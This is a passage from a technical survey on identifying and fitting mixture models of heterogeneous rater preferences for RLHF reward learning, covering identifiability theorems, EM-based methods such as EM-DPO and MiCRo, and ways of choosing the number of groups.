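For two groups, a short calculation recovers the parameters. Let $\pi$ be the first group's share and $d_j$ the gap between the groups' probabilities on question $j$. The covariance between answers to questions $i$ and $j$ is $c_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)\,d_i d_j$. Subtract each question's average from its answers, and the average product of all three is $m = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,d_1 d_2 d_3$. The gaps cancel in the ratio

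$$\frac{m^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)},$$

which gives $\pi$, up to swapping the groups' names. The covariances then give the gaps, and the gaps and the pooled shares together give each group's probabilities. The calculation breaks down if the groups agree on one of the three questions, because its gap is then zero and the ratio is undefined. Exactly opposed groups, which defeat anonymous pairwise data, cause no difficulty here.

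For more groups, Allman and colleagues use a theorem about three-way tables that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. They sort the questions into three bundles and treat each bundle as a single question whose possible answers are all the patterns of "yes" and "no" within it. A bundle of $b$ questions has $2^b$ patterns and contributes the smaller of $2^b$ and $K$ to a total. The groups are generically identifiable if the total is at least $2K+2$. Two bundles of $\lceil\log_2 K\rceil$ questions contribute $K$ each, and a third bundle of one question contributes 2, which brings the total to exactly $2K+2$.

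The formula gives a sufficient number of questions, and fewer might be enough for some values of $K$. But here too, having at least as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee that the groups can be identified. Three groups require at least five questions, even though four questions give 15 free pattern probabilities for 14 unknowns. Allman and colleagues cite an analysis by Leo Goodman showing that with four questions the model can produce only a 13-dimensional set of distributions, so a continuous range of different groups fits the same data.

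Preference datasets often violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the number of groups is known and that all raters answer the same questions, so that a researcher can count how often each pattern of answers occurs. If raters write their own prompts, hardly any two of them answer the same question. The researcher must then use features to relate answers to different questions, and gaps in the features can look like group differences. For example, if everyone prefers working code to polite prose but the features measure only politeness, raters who mostly ask about programming will seem to belong to a group that dislikes politeness.

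It is also doubtful that one rater's choices are independent within a group. Liu and colleagues note that raters differ in expertise, attention and consistency as well as in values. Suppose all raters prefer accurate answers, but half choose them 95% of the time and the other half 65%. Across two comparisons, a randomly chosen rater would pick the accurate answer both times 66% of the time, rather than the 64% expected if the choices were independent. With enough data, a latent class model will split these raters into two groups, even though they all prefer accurate answers.

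The theorem allows each group's probability on each question to vary freely, but a logit model with shared features ties these probabilities together through a reward function. The restricted set of parameters can have measure zero in the larger space, so in principle it could consist entirely of exceptions to the theorem. Allman and colleagues had to rule this out separately for models with fixed group sizes. With two groups, the exceptions are explicit, and a researcher needs only three questions on which the groups differ.

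### Recovering groups and sorting raters

A researcher can know exactly what the groups prefer and still be unable to tell which group a given rater belongs to. Adding raters improves the estimates of the groups' preferences but adds no evidence about any one rater.

Suppose there are two equal groups with known choice probabilities, 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, on every contested comparison (one on which the groups tend to choose differently). The best rule assigns each rater to the group that matches most of their choices. After $m$ comparisons, with $m$ odd, the probability of a wrong assignment is the probability that a rater goes against their own group more than half the time:

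$$\sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\, 0.2^{\,j}\, 0.8^{\,m-j}.$$

The table gives this error, as well as the error for weaker preferences and for data in which each comparison has only a one-in-five chance of being contested. Both groups choose alike on uncontested comparisons, so those answers carry no information about group membership. A coin toss settles any ties.

| Comparisons per rater | 0.8 and 0.2, all contested | 0.6 and 0.4, all contested | 0.8 and 0.2, one in five contested |
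|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 44% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% | 29% |
| 9 | 2% | 27% | 21% |

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, reducing the error to 10% takes about 40 contested comparisons, and reducing it to 2% takes about 100. When only one pair in five is contested, nine comparisons do no better than a single contested one. Even 45 comparisons, which include nine contested ones on average, leave an error of about 3%, because some raters see fewer than nine contested pairs. These figures are optimistic, since in practice the researcher must estimate the choice probabilities.

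Sorting raters and then describing the groups from the same choices can make groups appear where none exist. Suppose raters who click at random each answer three questions about length, and are sorted by majority into a "long" group and a "short" group. Within each group, 75% of the choices will match the label on average, because at least two of each rater's three choices must match. The same procedure gives 84% for the real 80% groups, so the two results look similar. The difference is clearer in a fourth choice that wasn't used for sorting, which matches the label 74% of the time for the real groups and 50% of the time for the random clickers.

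### Guarantees for linked comparisons

Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, turn the correlation argument into an algorithm with a guarantee. In their setting there are $n$ items and $r$ groups, and each rater judges $\ell$ pairs from a fixed list. Code each choice as +1 or −1, and let the vector $P_a$ hold group $a$'s average choice on every pair in the list. Averaging the product of a rater's choices on two different pairs gives, up to a constant, an entry of the matrix

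$$M_2 = \sum_{a=1}^{r} q_a\, P_a P_a^\top,$$

where $q_a$ is the group's share. Products of three choices give a similar three-way array, so each rater must judge at least three pairs. The algorithm fills in the entries that these products can't supply and splits the two arrays into the groups' vectors and shares. It then turns each vector into item scores by simulating a random walk that tends to move from losing items to winning ones. Items where the walk spends more time get higher scores.

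The guarantee requires $M_2$ to have rank $r$, which means no group's vector is a weighted sum of the others. The groups' vectors must also be reasonably distinct, and the list of pairs must connect all the items well. For groups of similar size, the number of raters required grows in proportion to $r^{3.5} n^3 (\log n)^4$, provided $r$ is much smaller than $n^{2/7}$. The formula describes only how the requirement grows, so it is not suited to planning a study. With 100 items, $n^{2/7}$ is less than 4, and putting two groups into the formula with a constant of one gives about 5 billion raters.

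The rank condition also excludes exactly opposed groups. If $P_2 = -P_1$, then $M_2$ reduces to $P_1 P_1^\top$, which has rank one. For nearly opposed groups, the smallest singular value of $M_2$ is close to zero, and the required sample becomes very large. This is a limitation of the algorithm, since the data still identify the groups. In the opposed case, $M_2$ gives $P_1$ up to its sign. If the groups differ in size, the population's average choices, which the algorithm doesn't use, then give the shares. If they are equal in size, $M_2$ alone identifies them. A researcher studying a polarised question would need to include those averages.

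*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) clusters the raters first and then fits a Bradley–Terry model to each cluster. With $m$ items there are $m(m-1)/2$ possible comparisons, and each rater makes only a few of them. Two raters from the same group may have no comparison in common, so clustering them by their raw answers works badly. Wu and colleagues summarise each rater by a net-win vector, which records how often the rater chose each item minus how often they rejected it. This preserves most of the distance between groups while removing most of the noise. The algorithm then projects the net-win vectors onto the $r$ directions that best describe them and groups raters whose projected vectors are close.

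Wu and colleagues prove that if there are about as many raters as items, each rater needs roughly $r^2$ comparisons, multiplied by a power of $\log m$, for the algorithm to sort all but a small fraction of raters correctly. Because the constants in the proof are large, the explicit condition for two groups, 1,200 raters and 1,200 items requires about 365,000 comparisons per rater, and it guarantees only that at most 14% of each group end up in the wrong cluster. In simulations of that size, clustering by net wins needed far fewer comparisons than standard spectral clustering of the raw answers. Simple clustering of the raw answers never came close to recovering the groups.

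Misplacing a small fraction of raters adds only a small error to a cluster's estimated scores, because the error bound grows in proportion to that fraction. For this argument to work, the algorithm splits the comparisons into two samples, using one to sort raters into clusters and the other to estimate scores. The split guards against groups looking more consistent than they are because the same choices were used to define and describe them.

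The theorem assumes equal-sized groups whose item scores are independent random draws. Two such groups order about half of all pairs differently, so the guarantee doesn't cover groups that agree on most questions and disagree on a few. The theorem also assumes a common set of items, but a response in a language model dataset usually appears only once. A natural substitute for net wins is to subtract the rejected response's features from the chosen one's in each of a rater's comparisons, then add up the differences. This sum equals the net-win vector when each item has its own feature, but the theorem doesn't automatically extend to it.

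Later research on language models applies similar ideas with weaker guarantees about the groups. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) measures the distance between two raters' data as the largest gap in average log-likelihood that any allowed reward function can produce between them. Because this distance depends on the prompts as well as the choices, two raters with the same values can look far apart if one judged clear-cut pairs and the other judged close calls. Its main clustering theorem is about the value of the resulting policies and doesn't establish that raters are grouped with others who share their preferences. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise assigns each rater to exactly one cluster and trains a model for each. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) uses identifiers to infer clusters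 and to estimate each rater's accuracy relative to the majority or to a cluster. A consistent member of a minority will look inaccurate when judged against the majority.

### Learning about one rater and learning about a group

Could a developer avoid groups altogether and learn each rater's preferences separately? Chidambaram and colleagues show what this would take when rewards are linear. If $\delta_j$ is the feature difference in comparison $j$, then

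$$\beta^\top \delta_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the rater's probability of choosing the first response. Each comparison gives one linear equation in the rater's weights $\beta$. With $d$ features there are $d$ unknown weights, so a unique solution requires $d$ comparisons whose feature differences point in independent directions. For a reward model with 4,000 features, each rater would have to make at least 4,000 comparisons.

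Even this is optimistic, because the equations use the probabilities $p_j$, and a single choice shows only which response won. Estimating the probabilities would take repeated answers or many more comparisons than features. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that for realistic reward models, the number of comparisons needed per rater would grow without limit as the models become richer.

A mixture with few groups needs much less data from each rater because everyone in a group shares the same weights. With 1,000 raters and 4,000 features, fitting a separate reward function for each rater means estimating 4 million weights. A mixture of three groups has 12,000 weights and two free group shares. If each rater makes 20 comparisons, the dataset has 20,000 choices, which is far too few for the separate functions but more than the number of unknowns in the mixture. Each rater's 20 choices only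 have to indicate which group the rater belongs to, because the group's weights are estimated from the choices of all its members. Even so, 20,000 choices might be too few for precise estimates.

These reductions depend on members of a group having the same preferences. A weaker assumption is that each rater has their own scores, which combine a few underlying patterns of taste. Wu and colleagues describe a 2014 result by Yu Lu and Sahand Negahban for this case. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the total number of comparisons needed is proportional to the number of patterns multiplied by the number of raters or items, whichever is larger. The result bounds the total error over all raters, so the estimates for some individuals could still be poor.

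### What two labels per rater can show

To train a single language model that maximises the average reward across groups, Shirali and colleagues require only that each comparison come with one other by the same person. They prove that it is impossible to recover even the ranking of responses by average reward from anonymous data, and that no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can consistently estimate the variance of reward differences from such data. With pairs of linked comparisons, that variance can be estimated approximately.

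One way to estimate how much rewards vary across raters is to train a model $J$ to predict the probability that one rater chooses a particular response in each of two comparisons, and then give it the same comparison twice. Let $J_1$ be the predicted probability that the rater chooses a given response both times, and $J_2$ the probability that the rater chooses that response and then the other. The sum $J_1 + J_2$ is the population's average choice probability, so $J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2$ is the variance of that probability across raters. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average reward difference converts this into a variance of rewards. No rater has to judge the same comparison twice, but the model must generalise correctly from pairs of different comparisons.

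For the two equal groups with 80% consistency, $J_1 = 0.34$ and $J_2 = 0.16$, so the choice probability has a variance of 0.09. Dividing this by the square of the logistic function's slope at zero, which is ¼, gives an estimated reward variance of 1.44. The groups' actual reward differences are ±1.39, with a variance of 1.92. The method detects the disagreement but underestimates its variance by a quarter because it treats the logistic function as a straight line.

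Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct the training objective of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three equally common types of rater. The standard method favoured a compromise response, although responses that suited particular types had higher average reward. The corrected method favoured these higher-reward responses, and did so more strongly when the researchers made the correction larger than their theory recommends. Their experiments with a language model, Llama-3-8B, tested a different method, which requires a label from every type of rater on every comparison.

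The variance alone can't show whether raters form groups, because two opposed groups and a smooth spread of preferences can have the same variance. Linked pairs provide more information, at least if rewards are linear and features vary freely around zero. In that case, single choices determine the odd moments of the weights, as the series for the logistic function shows, and products of two choices by the same rater determine the even moments. Together, these moments identify the full distribution of weights under the same condition on large weights as for choices among three responses. But the higher moments have tiny effects on choices when reward differences are small, so estimating them would take far more data than estimating the variance.

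## Fitting the mixture and choosing the number of groups

Linked choices can identify the groups, but a researcher still has to find the reward functions and group shares that fit the data best. Let $p_{k,ij}$ be the probability that component $k$ gives to rater $i$'s $j$th choice. The log-likelihood of a finite mixture is

$$\ell = \sum_i \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{k,ij}.$$

With one component, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and for linear rewards the log-likelihood has a single peak. With several components, there is a sum inside the logarithm. *RE-PO* (2025), which presents a method for finding wrong labels in preference data, derives a likelihood of the same form and notes that it is non-convex and couples all the unknowns.

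Researchers usually fit the mixture with expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between two easier problems. If they knew every rater's group, they would only need to fit $K$ ordinary Bradley–Terry models. If they instead knew the reward functions and group shares, they could calculate the membership probabilities with a simple ratio.

### One round of EM

EM-DPO, the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues, combines EM with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats the change in a response's log-probability during training as its reward. If $M_0$ is the language model before this training and $M_k$ is component $k$'s trained copy, the reward is

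$$r_k(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{M_k(y \mid x)}{M_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant (0.1 in their experiments). Each component is therefore a language model in its own right.

The E-step computes each rater's membership probabilities from the current shares and models:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_{j} p_{k,ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \pi_l \prod_{j} p_{l,ij}}.$$

Suppose two components have equal shares and a rater has made four choices. The table gives the probability of each choice under each component, and the probability that the rater belongs to component 1 given that choice alone.

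| Choice | Component 1 | Component 2 | Membership in component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| All four together | 0.302 | 0.036 | 0.89 |

No single choice gives a membership probability above 0.75, but the product of all four gives 0.89. The increase comes entirely from knowing that the same person made all four choices.

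The M-step updates everything else. The new share of component $k$ is the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over raters. Each component then trains on the choices of all raters, weighted by membership, to maximise

$$\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log p_{k,ij}.$$

The rater in the table counts as 0.89 of a rater in component 1's training data and 0.11 of a rater in component 2's. The next round begins with a new E-step that uses the updated models.

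The E-step leaves out the probability that a rater in each group would see a given prompt. This is harmless if developers assign prompts at random, as Chidambaram and colleagues assume, because that probability is the same for every group and cancels. If raters write their own prompts, the probability no longer cancels, and a rater's choice of topic is evidence about their group.

Why does alternating work? For any weights $\gamma_{ik}$ that sum to one over the components,

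$$\log \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j p_{k,ij} \;\ge\; \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \log \frac{\pi_k \prod_j p_{k,ij}}{\gamma_{ik}},$$

with equality when the weights are the membership probabilities. The E-step makes the two sides equal, and the M-step raises the right-hand side, so the likelihood can't fall. This holds even if the M-step stops early, as long as it makes some progress. EM-DPO relies on that, since Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds with one pass over the data in each.

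Shirali and colleagues object that EM-DPO lacks guarantees, while Chidambaram and colleagues say that EM has better guarantees than the hard clustering used in earlier methods. Both can be right, because each iteration of EM is guaranteed not to lower the likelihood, but EM isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

Fitting the mixture takes a lot of computation because every component has to score every response. Li and colleagues reduce the computation for long rankings by scoring a few responses exactly and extrapolating to the rest from the gradient of the score. They describe the error as under 5%, but this is the average squared relative error. For the responses furthest from an exactly scored one, a typical error is therefore about 20% of the score.

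### Assigning raters, rankings or single comparisons

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) changes the E-step by assigning each rater entirely to the component that gives the rater's choices the highest probability. It then trains each component only on its own raters, which takes less compute than training every component on all the data. But the assignment rule leaves out the group shares, which matters when one group is small. If component 1 in the worked example had a 10% share, the rater's probability of belonging to it would be 0.48. EM would split the rater almost evenly between the components, whereas the MaxMin-RLHF rule would still assign the rater entirely to component 1.

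Assigning each rater outright to one group also exaggerates how consistent the groups are. In the earlier example with three choices per rater, sorting by majority made groups that were 80% consistent look 84% consistent. Repeating the two steps doesn't correct the figure, because the same raters end up in the same clusters. EM avoids this bias in large samples because it counts a rater whose choices split two to one partly towards each group.

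Li and colleagues' method assigns rankings fractionally to components but treats each one separately, so two rankings by the same person can belong mostly to different components. This suits data in which the clusters are criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, because one person can apply both. When used to find groups of raters, the method discards the evidence from knowing which rankings came from the same person.

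Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, go further and let the weights depend on the prompt. Their model gives a single comparison the probability

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big),$$

where a small neural network computes the weights $f_k(x)$ from the text of the prompt. A second stage retrains this network with extra context, such as an instruction describing what the user wants. For each training example, the target weight of component $k$ is proportional to $f_k\, p_k^{1/\tau}$, where $p_k$ is the probability it gives to the observed choice and $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau = 1$, this would be exactly the E-step for a single comparison. Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or less, which amounts to outright assignment. If one component gives the choice a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.7, the first gets practically all the weight.

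MiCRo's components need not correspond to groups of people. Its training objective doesn't use information about who made each comparison, so one person's choices can belong to any number of components. For example, someone who likes rigour in answers about physics and jokes in birthday messages could make choices that belong to two different components. In two of the training datasets, responses have ratings on several attributes, and Shen and colleagues made a separate comparison from each attribute. If one response is more verbose and the other more coherent, the same pair appears twice with opposite winners, even if a single person gave all the ratings. A component that learns to favour verbose answers from these comparisons has learned an attribute, which doesn't show that any group of raters wants verbosity.

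### Does a mixture predict better than a single model?

Shen and colleagues motivate the mixture with a theorem. They show that if groups differ, the average loss of any single Bradley–Terry model (the negative log of the probability it gives to each observed choice) is at least

$$2\rho K\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_k(\bar p_k)\big] + H.$$

Here $\rho$ is a lower bound on every group's share, and $\bar p_k$ is group $k$'s probability of preferring the first response, averaged over pairs drawn for a prompt. $H$ is the average uncertainty of a choice when the group is known. The paper calls the excess over $H$ irreducible.

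As stated, the bound does not show a positive excess. Shen and colleagues assume that both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same language model. Swapping the two responses turns a probability of $p$ into $1-p$, so every group's average over pairs is one half and the variance between groups is zero. Taking the variance for each pair before averaging keeps the proof valid and gives a positive excess whenever groups disagree about particular pairs.

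The larger problem is that the benchmark, $H$, is the loss of a predictor that is given each rater's group. A mixture without information on the rater or context lacks this input, as does the pooled model. Chakraborty and colleagues derive that the pooled loss is smallest when the model predicts the share-weighted average of the groups' probabilities. A mixture with no information about the rater predicts the same average.

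Suppose two equal groups choose response $a$ 90% and 10% of the time. A single model and the mixture both predict 50% and have a loss of 0.693, while a predictor that knew the group would have a loss of 0.325. The mixture therefore cannot reduce the theorem's excess loss either.

A mixture can fit several connected pairs better than a single reward function, which may be unable to match all the pooled probabilities, but the advantage is often small. In the earlier example with three responses, half the raters had rewards of 3, 0 and −3 and the rest were indifferent. If all three pairs are equally common, replacing the best single model with the true mixture lowers the average loss by 0.008. If each rater's group were also known, the total reduction would be 0.174, about twenty times as much.

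The mixture becomes much more useful once a rater has made other choices. Suppose the rater in the worked E-step faces a new question on which the components choose the first response 80% and 20% of the time. Weighting these by the rater's membership probabilities gives a prediction of 74%, while the pooled prediction is 50%. Context can help in a similar way. An instruction that the user wants a technically exact answer, for example, provides information about the coming choice that the pooled data lack.

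### How the fit goes wrong

The solution EM reaches depends on its starting values. Chidambaram and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that EM may stop at a saddle point, where the likelihood is flat but not at a peak. Their algorithm, as written, starts at such a point because it uses equal shares and $K$ copies of the same language model. The copies all assign the same probability to any given choice, so the E-step assigns every rater equally to every component. The M-step then trains every copy on the same data with the same weights. Unless randomness in training separates the copies, they remain identical and the mixture is equivalent to a single pooled model.

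To avoid this, Chidambaram and colleagues start from groups found by k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They suggest that raters' demographics or a language model's judgments might provide better starting groups. Any choice of starting groups can influence the final ones. For example, clustering raters by the texts they preferred may group them by what they asked about, and EM may never move far from that grouping.

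Even with a sensible starting point, there can be several good solutions. Suppose raters prefer either long or short answers and, independently, either formal or casual ones, and the four resulting types are equally common. A mixture with two components can split the raters by length or by formality. If both preferences are equally strong and each rater answers several questions about each, the two splits fit equally well, and small changes to either make the fit worse. One run might find only the disagreement about length and another only the disagreement about formality, though both are real. Researchers should therefore run EM from many starting points, keep the solution with the highest likelihood, and compare it with the others.

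A component can also lose its raters. A component with few raters trains on little data in the M-step and fits new choices poorly, so the next E-step may assign it even fewer. Once its share reaches zero, it stays at zero because each rater's probability of belonging to it is proportional to that share. Assigning each rater outright to one component makes this worse, since a component with no raters has no data to train on.

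MiCRo guards against such a collapse with a penalty that pushes the weights $f_k(x)$ towards equality. The penalty keeps all the components in use but distorts their sizes, which makes the weights a poor guide to how many people hold a view. Suppose a 90% group chooses one kind of response nine times out of ten, a 10% group chooses it one time in ten, and the model already knows these probabilities. At the penalty strength Shen and colleagues use, the best-fitting shares would be about 73% and 27%.

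The components are numbered arbitrarily, which matters only when researchers compare fits. Component 1 in one run may be component 3 in the next, and a solution with four components can be numbered in 24 ways. Averaging component 1's reward over several runs would therefore mix different groups. Researchers first have to match components across runs, for instance by choosing the numbering that keeps the most raters in the same component.

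Neural reward models add another problem because they can memorise individual choices. Suppose a rater clicks at random and starts with a membership probability of 0.6 in the first of two components. That component gives the rater's data more weight, so it might memorise them better and raise the probability of each of four choices to 0.7, while the other component reaches only 0.6. If the components have equal shares, the next E-step raises the membership probability to 0.65. Repeated rounds can make the assignment look confident even though it came from an arbitrary starting value.

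Several precautions reduce this risk. Shen and colleagues keep a trained reward model frozen and fit only a linear layer for each component, which limits how much each component can memorise. Stopping training early also helps. A stricter method is to compute each rater's membership probabilities from choices that the current models haven't trained on.

### Choosing the number of components

EM needs the number of components $K$ in advance. The likelihood on the training data can't determine it, because a mixture with an extra component can always fit at least as well as one without. Statisticians often subtract a penalty for the number of parameters. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adding $q$ parameters is worthwhile only if the log-likelihood rises by more than

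$$\tfrac12\, q \log n,$$

where $n$ is the sample size. With linear rewards on 20 features, an extra component adds 20 weights and one share. For 1,000 raters who make 20 choices each, the log-likelihood must then rise by about 73 if $n$ counts raters, or 104 if it counts choices. It isn't obvious which count to use, since a rater's choices aren't independent of each other.

BIC doesn't work well for large reward models. With 4,000 features and $n$ set to the number of raters, a second component would have to raise the log-likelihood by 13,819. Guessing all 20,000 choices by coin toss gives a log-likelihood of −13,863, and no model can exceed zero, so the most any model can gain over guessing is 13,863. BIC would therefore reject a second component in practically any dataset of this size, even if it contained two sharply different groups. The standard justification for BIC also assumes that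 the parameters are identifiable, but the data don't determine the rewards of a surplus component, which describes a group with no members.

Held-out data avoid counting parameters. Researchers can hold out choices in two ways, which test different things:

- They can set aside some choices from each rater, compute membership probabilities from the rest, and score the predictions for the missing choices. This tests whether the components help to predict people the model already knows.
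- They can set aside whole raters and compute the probability of each one's full record. This tests whether the components describe the population, including people who weren't in the training data.

In both cases, the score needs to account for how a rater's choices are related. Scoring each of a new rater's choices without using the others tests only the pooled probabilities, which may be the same for several quite different mixtures.

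Published methods have used looser tests. Chidambaram and colleagues generated validation data from each known group, found the component with the highest reward margin for that group (the reward for preferred responses minus the reward for rejected ones), and looked at how the margin changed with $K$. Accuracy showed no trend, but the margins peaked at $K=4$ or rose only slightly beyond it, so they chose four components for both datasets. One dataset simulated people from four countries, but the other was built from only three personalities.

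The test is biased towards larger mixtures, because taking the best of more components gives each group more chances of a good match. It also requires data sorted by group, which researchers looking for unknown groups don't have. The margin measures how much higher a component scores the chosen responses than the rejected ones, so it can rise without the predicted probabilities becoming more accurate.

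Shen and colleagues report that too few components hurt performance, while extra ones tend to get low weights and do little harm. They suggest merging components whose predictions on held-out data are highly correlated. Li and colleagues similarly found no significant gain from using more than 12 components on data with 12 simulated profiles, although they had set $K$ to 12 because they knew the number of profiles. These results support choosing too many components rather than too few when the aim is prediction, but not when the aim is to count the groups, because surplus components inflate the count.

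A researcher can also check whether the groups are stable by refitting the mixture from new starting points and on random resamples of the raters, then measuring how often two raters who share a component in one fit share one in another. If the groupings change widely between fits, they aren't reliable. Stable groupings are harder to interpret. An extra component may repeatedly capture raters who want the same things as everyone else but answer less consistently, or it may repeatedly divide a continuous range of preferences at the same point.

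### Groups or a continuum

Suppose there are no groups, and raters' probabilities of choosing the longer response are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If each rater answers three equivalent questions about length, a quarter of the raters will choose the longer response every time, a quarter twice, a quarter once and a quarter never.

Suppose instead that there are two equal groups, one choosing the longer response 79% of the time and the other 21%. The four outcomes are again equally common. A two-component mixture therefore fits data from the continuum perfectly, and more raters, more starting points or held-out data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

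The general reason is that the distribution of the number of long answers a rater chooses in $m$ equivalent questions depends on the population only through the first $m$ moments of the choice probability (the averages of its powers). A mixture with $K$ components can match the first $2K-1$ moments of any distribution. Two components can therefore always fit three choices per rater, three can fit five, and four can fit seven. In the example, five choices per rater would rule out two groups, but three groups that choose the long answer 11%, 50% and 89% of the time, with shares of 28%, 44% and 28%, would fit perfectly.

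The best number of components, $K$, depends partly on how many questions each rater answered. Researchers can therefore test whether raters fall into two groups, each with shared preferences, by checking whether two components remain enough as each rater answers more questions. If preferences form a continuum instead, longer records will keep supporting additional components. With only a few choices per rater, researchers have little chance of distinguishing the two cases.

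Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum. They defend discrete types as an approximation that is standard in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems, is easier to interpret and needs less data. These are good reasons to use a mixture as a summary. A developer might reasonably train three language models for a population with no natural divisions, much as a clothing company makes three sizes. The number of models would then depend on the cost of adding another and the benefit to users.

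### Models without separate groups

The random coefficients logit assumes that raters' weights vary continuously rather than falling into a few groups. If the weights follow a normal distribution, researchers estimate its mean and covariance by averaging the probability of each rater's record over many random draws of $\beta$. With 20 features, the model has 20 means and 210 variances and covariances, compared with 62 parameters for a mixture of three linear rewards. With 4,000 features, it would have about 8 million variances and covariances, so researchers would have to restrict them heavily.

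A logit model with normally distributed weights can't reveal separate groups of raters, even if they exist, because a normal distribution has only one peak. A finite mixture can split raters into groups even when their tastes vary continuously. Researchers can compare the two models on held-out raters, or combine them by letting weights vary smoothly within each component. The combined model may need fewer components than a plain mixture because a single component can cover a broad range of tastes. The apparent number of groups therefore also depends on how weights are allowed to vary within each component.

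Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, describes each rater with a list of numbers instead of assigning the rater to one of a few types. A neural network estimates these numbers from some of the rater's choices, and the reward model uses them as an additional input. Researchers can plot the estimates and look for clusters, but different sets of numbers for the same raters can give the same predictions. A gap in the plot may therefore come from how the network assigned the numbers, not from distinct groups of raters.

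Low-rank reward models are simpler and represent each rater's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, or factors, with weights that can take any value. Shi (2026), in *Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data*, points out that the data determine such factors only up to a transformation. For example, the same rewards could come from one factor for length and one for politeness, or from their sum and difference. Such a transformation would preserve clusters with a clear gap between them but change what each factor means.

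Ideal-point models, familiar from studies of voting, place raters and responses in the same space and assume that people prefer whatever is closest to them. With one dimension, a rater at $z$ compares responses at $w_a$ and $w_b$ by

$$(z-w_b)^2 - (z-w_a)^2 = 2z(w_a - w_b) - (w_a^2 - w_b^2).$$

The rater's position enters linearly, as in a random coefficients logit, and the last term is the same for everyone. This form lets a rater prefer medium-length answers to both very short and very long ones, which a reward linear in length can't express. Two clumps of positions would suggest groups, and an even spread would suggest a continuum, though the distances between positions depend on how the model measures them.

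Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also allow a continuous population. They argue that any fixed set of reward models will fail for people unlike those in the training data, and propose a transformer that infers a new person's rewards from a few example choices. They prove that one simplified transformer layer can't infer these rewards correctly from pairwise choices, even with unlimited examples, so they add response times as evidence of how strong each preference is. But the layer fails because it applies a fixed linear map to a summary of the choices. Chidambaram and colleagues show that unlimited choices over varied pairs do determine one rater's linear weights.

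Shi's own proposal, the preference simplex, lies between groups and a continuum. It keeps $K$ preference types but lets each rater blend them. If $h_k$ is the reward function of type $k$ and rater $i$ gives it weight $w_{ik}$, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one, then

$$r_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, h_k.$$

With three types, the raters lie in a triangle whose corners are the pure types. They may gather at the corners, as a finite mixture assumes, or spread across the triangle. The method first estimates every rater's rewards by maximum likelihood under this restriction, then estimates where the corners are, and then calculates each rater's weights from their position.

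Shi identifies the corners by assuming that every type has at least one pure rater, who holds only that type's preferences. If every rater were a mixture, many larger triangles could contain the same raters, and the data wouldn't determine which corners were right. The types must also be distinct enough that only one blend of types fits each rater. The model also assumes that raters rank a common set of items, which few language model datasets provide.

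A rater's blend of types is different from their membership probabilities. Suppose two types have reward differences of 3 and −3 between the responses in every pair. A rater who blends them equally has a reward difference of zero and chooses each response half the time. In a finite mixture, a membership probability of 0.5 means that, given the data so far, the rater is equally likely to belong to either component. Whichever component they belong to, they would choose the response it favours 95% of the time.

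A finite mixture can assign raters who fall between two types to one of them with near certainty. Suppose a rater who is an even blend of both types answers ten questions and sides with the first type on six. Each choice that favors the first type multiplies the odds of membership in it by about 20, and each choice that favors the second divides them by the same amount. A two-component mixture with equal shares therefore gives this rater a 99.8% probability of belonging to the first component. Only an exact five–five split would leave the rater unassigned, and that happens about a quarter of the time. The other three-quarters of such raters would appear to be near-certain members of one group.

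## Separating lasting disagreement from random error

In a fitted mixture, differences between components count as disagreement and variation within a component counts as error. How variation is divided between the two depends on the logit formula, the features and the number of components. Saravanan and colleagues use none of these and ask what the data alone can show about a single question.

### Three quantities for each question

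In their model, a rater who compares responses A and B may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference. Score these answers +1, −1 and 0. Each rater has a stable type, which determines how likely they are to give each answer. Let $m$ be a rater's average score on the question and $a$ the probability that the rater has no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

- $\mu = \mathbb{E}[m]$ is the mean preference.
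- $\tau = \operatorname{Var}(m)$ is the persistent disagreement, the variance between raters of their average scores.
- $\alpha = \mathbb{E}[a]$ is the share of answers with no strict preference.

In most preference datasets, raters must choose A or B, and in the model a rater with no preference chooses each with equal probability. The share of choices for A is $(1+\mu)/2$, so if raters choose A 70% of the time, $\mu = 0.4$.

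$\tau$ measures how much raters' averages differ, so it is zero whenever all raters have the same average, even if each rater's choices are erratic. The table shows three populations that each choose A 70% of the time.

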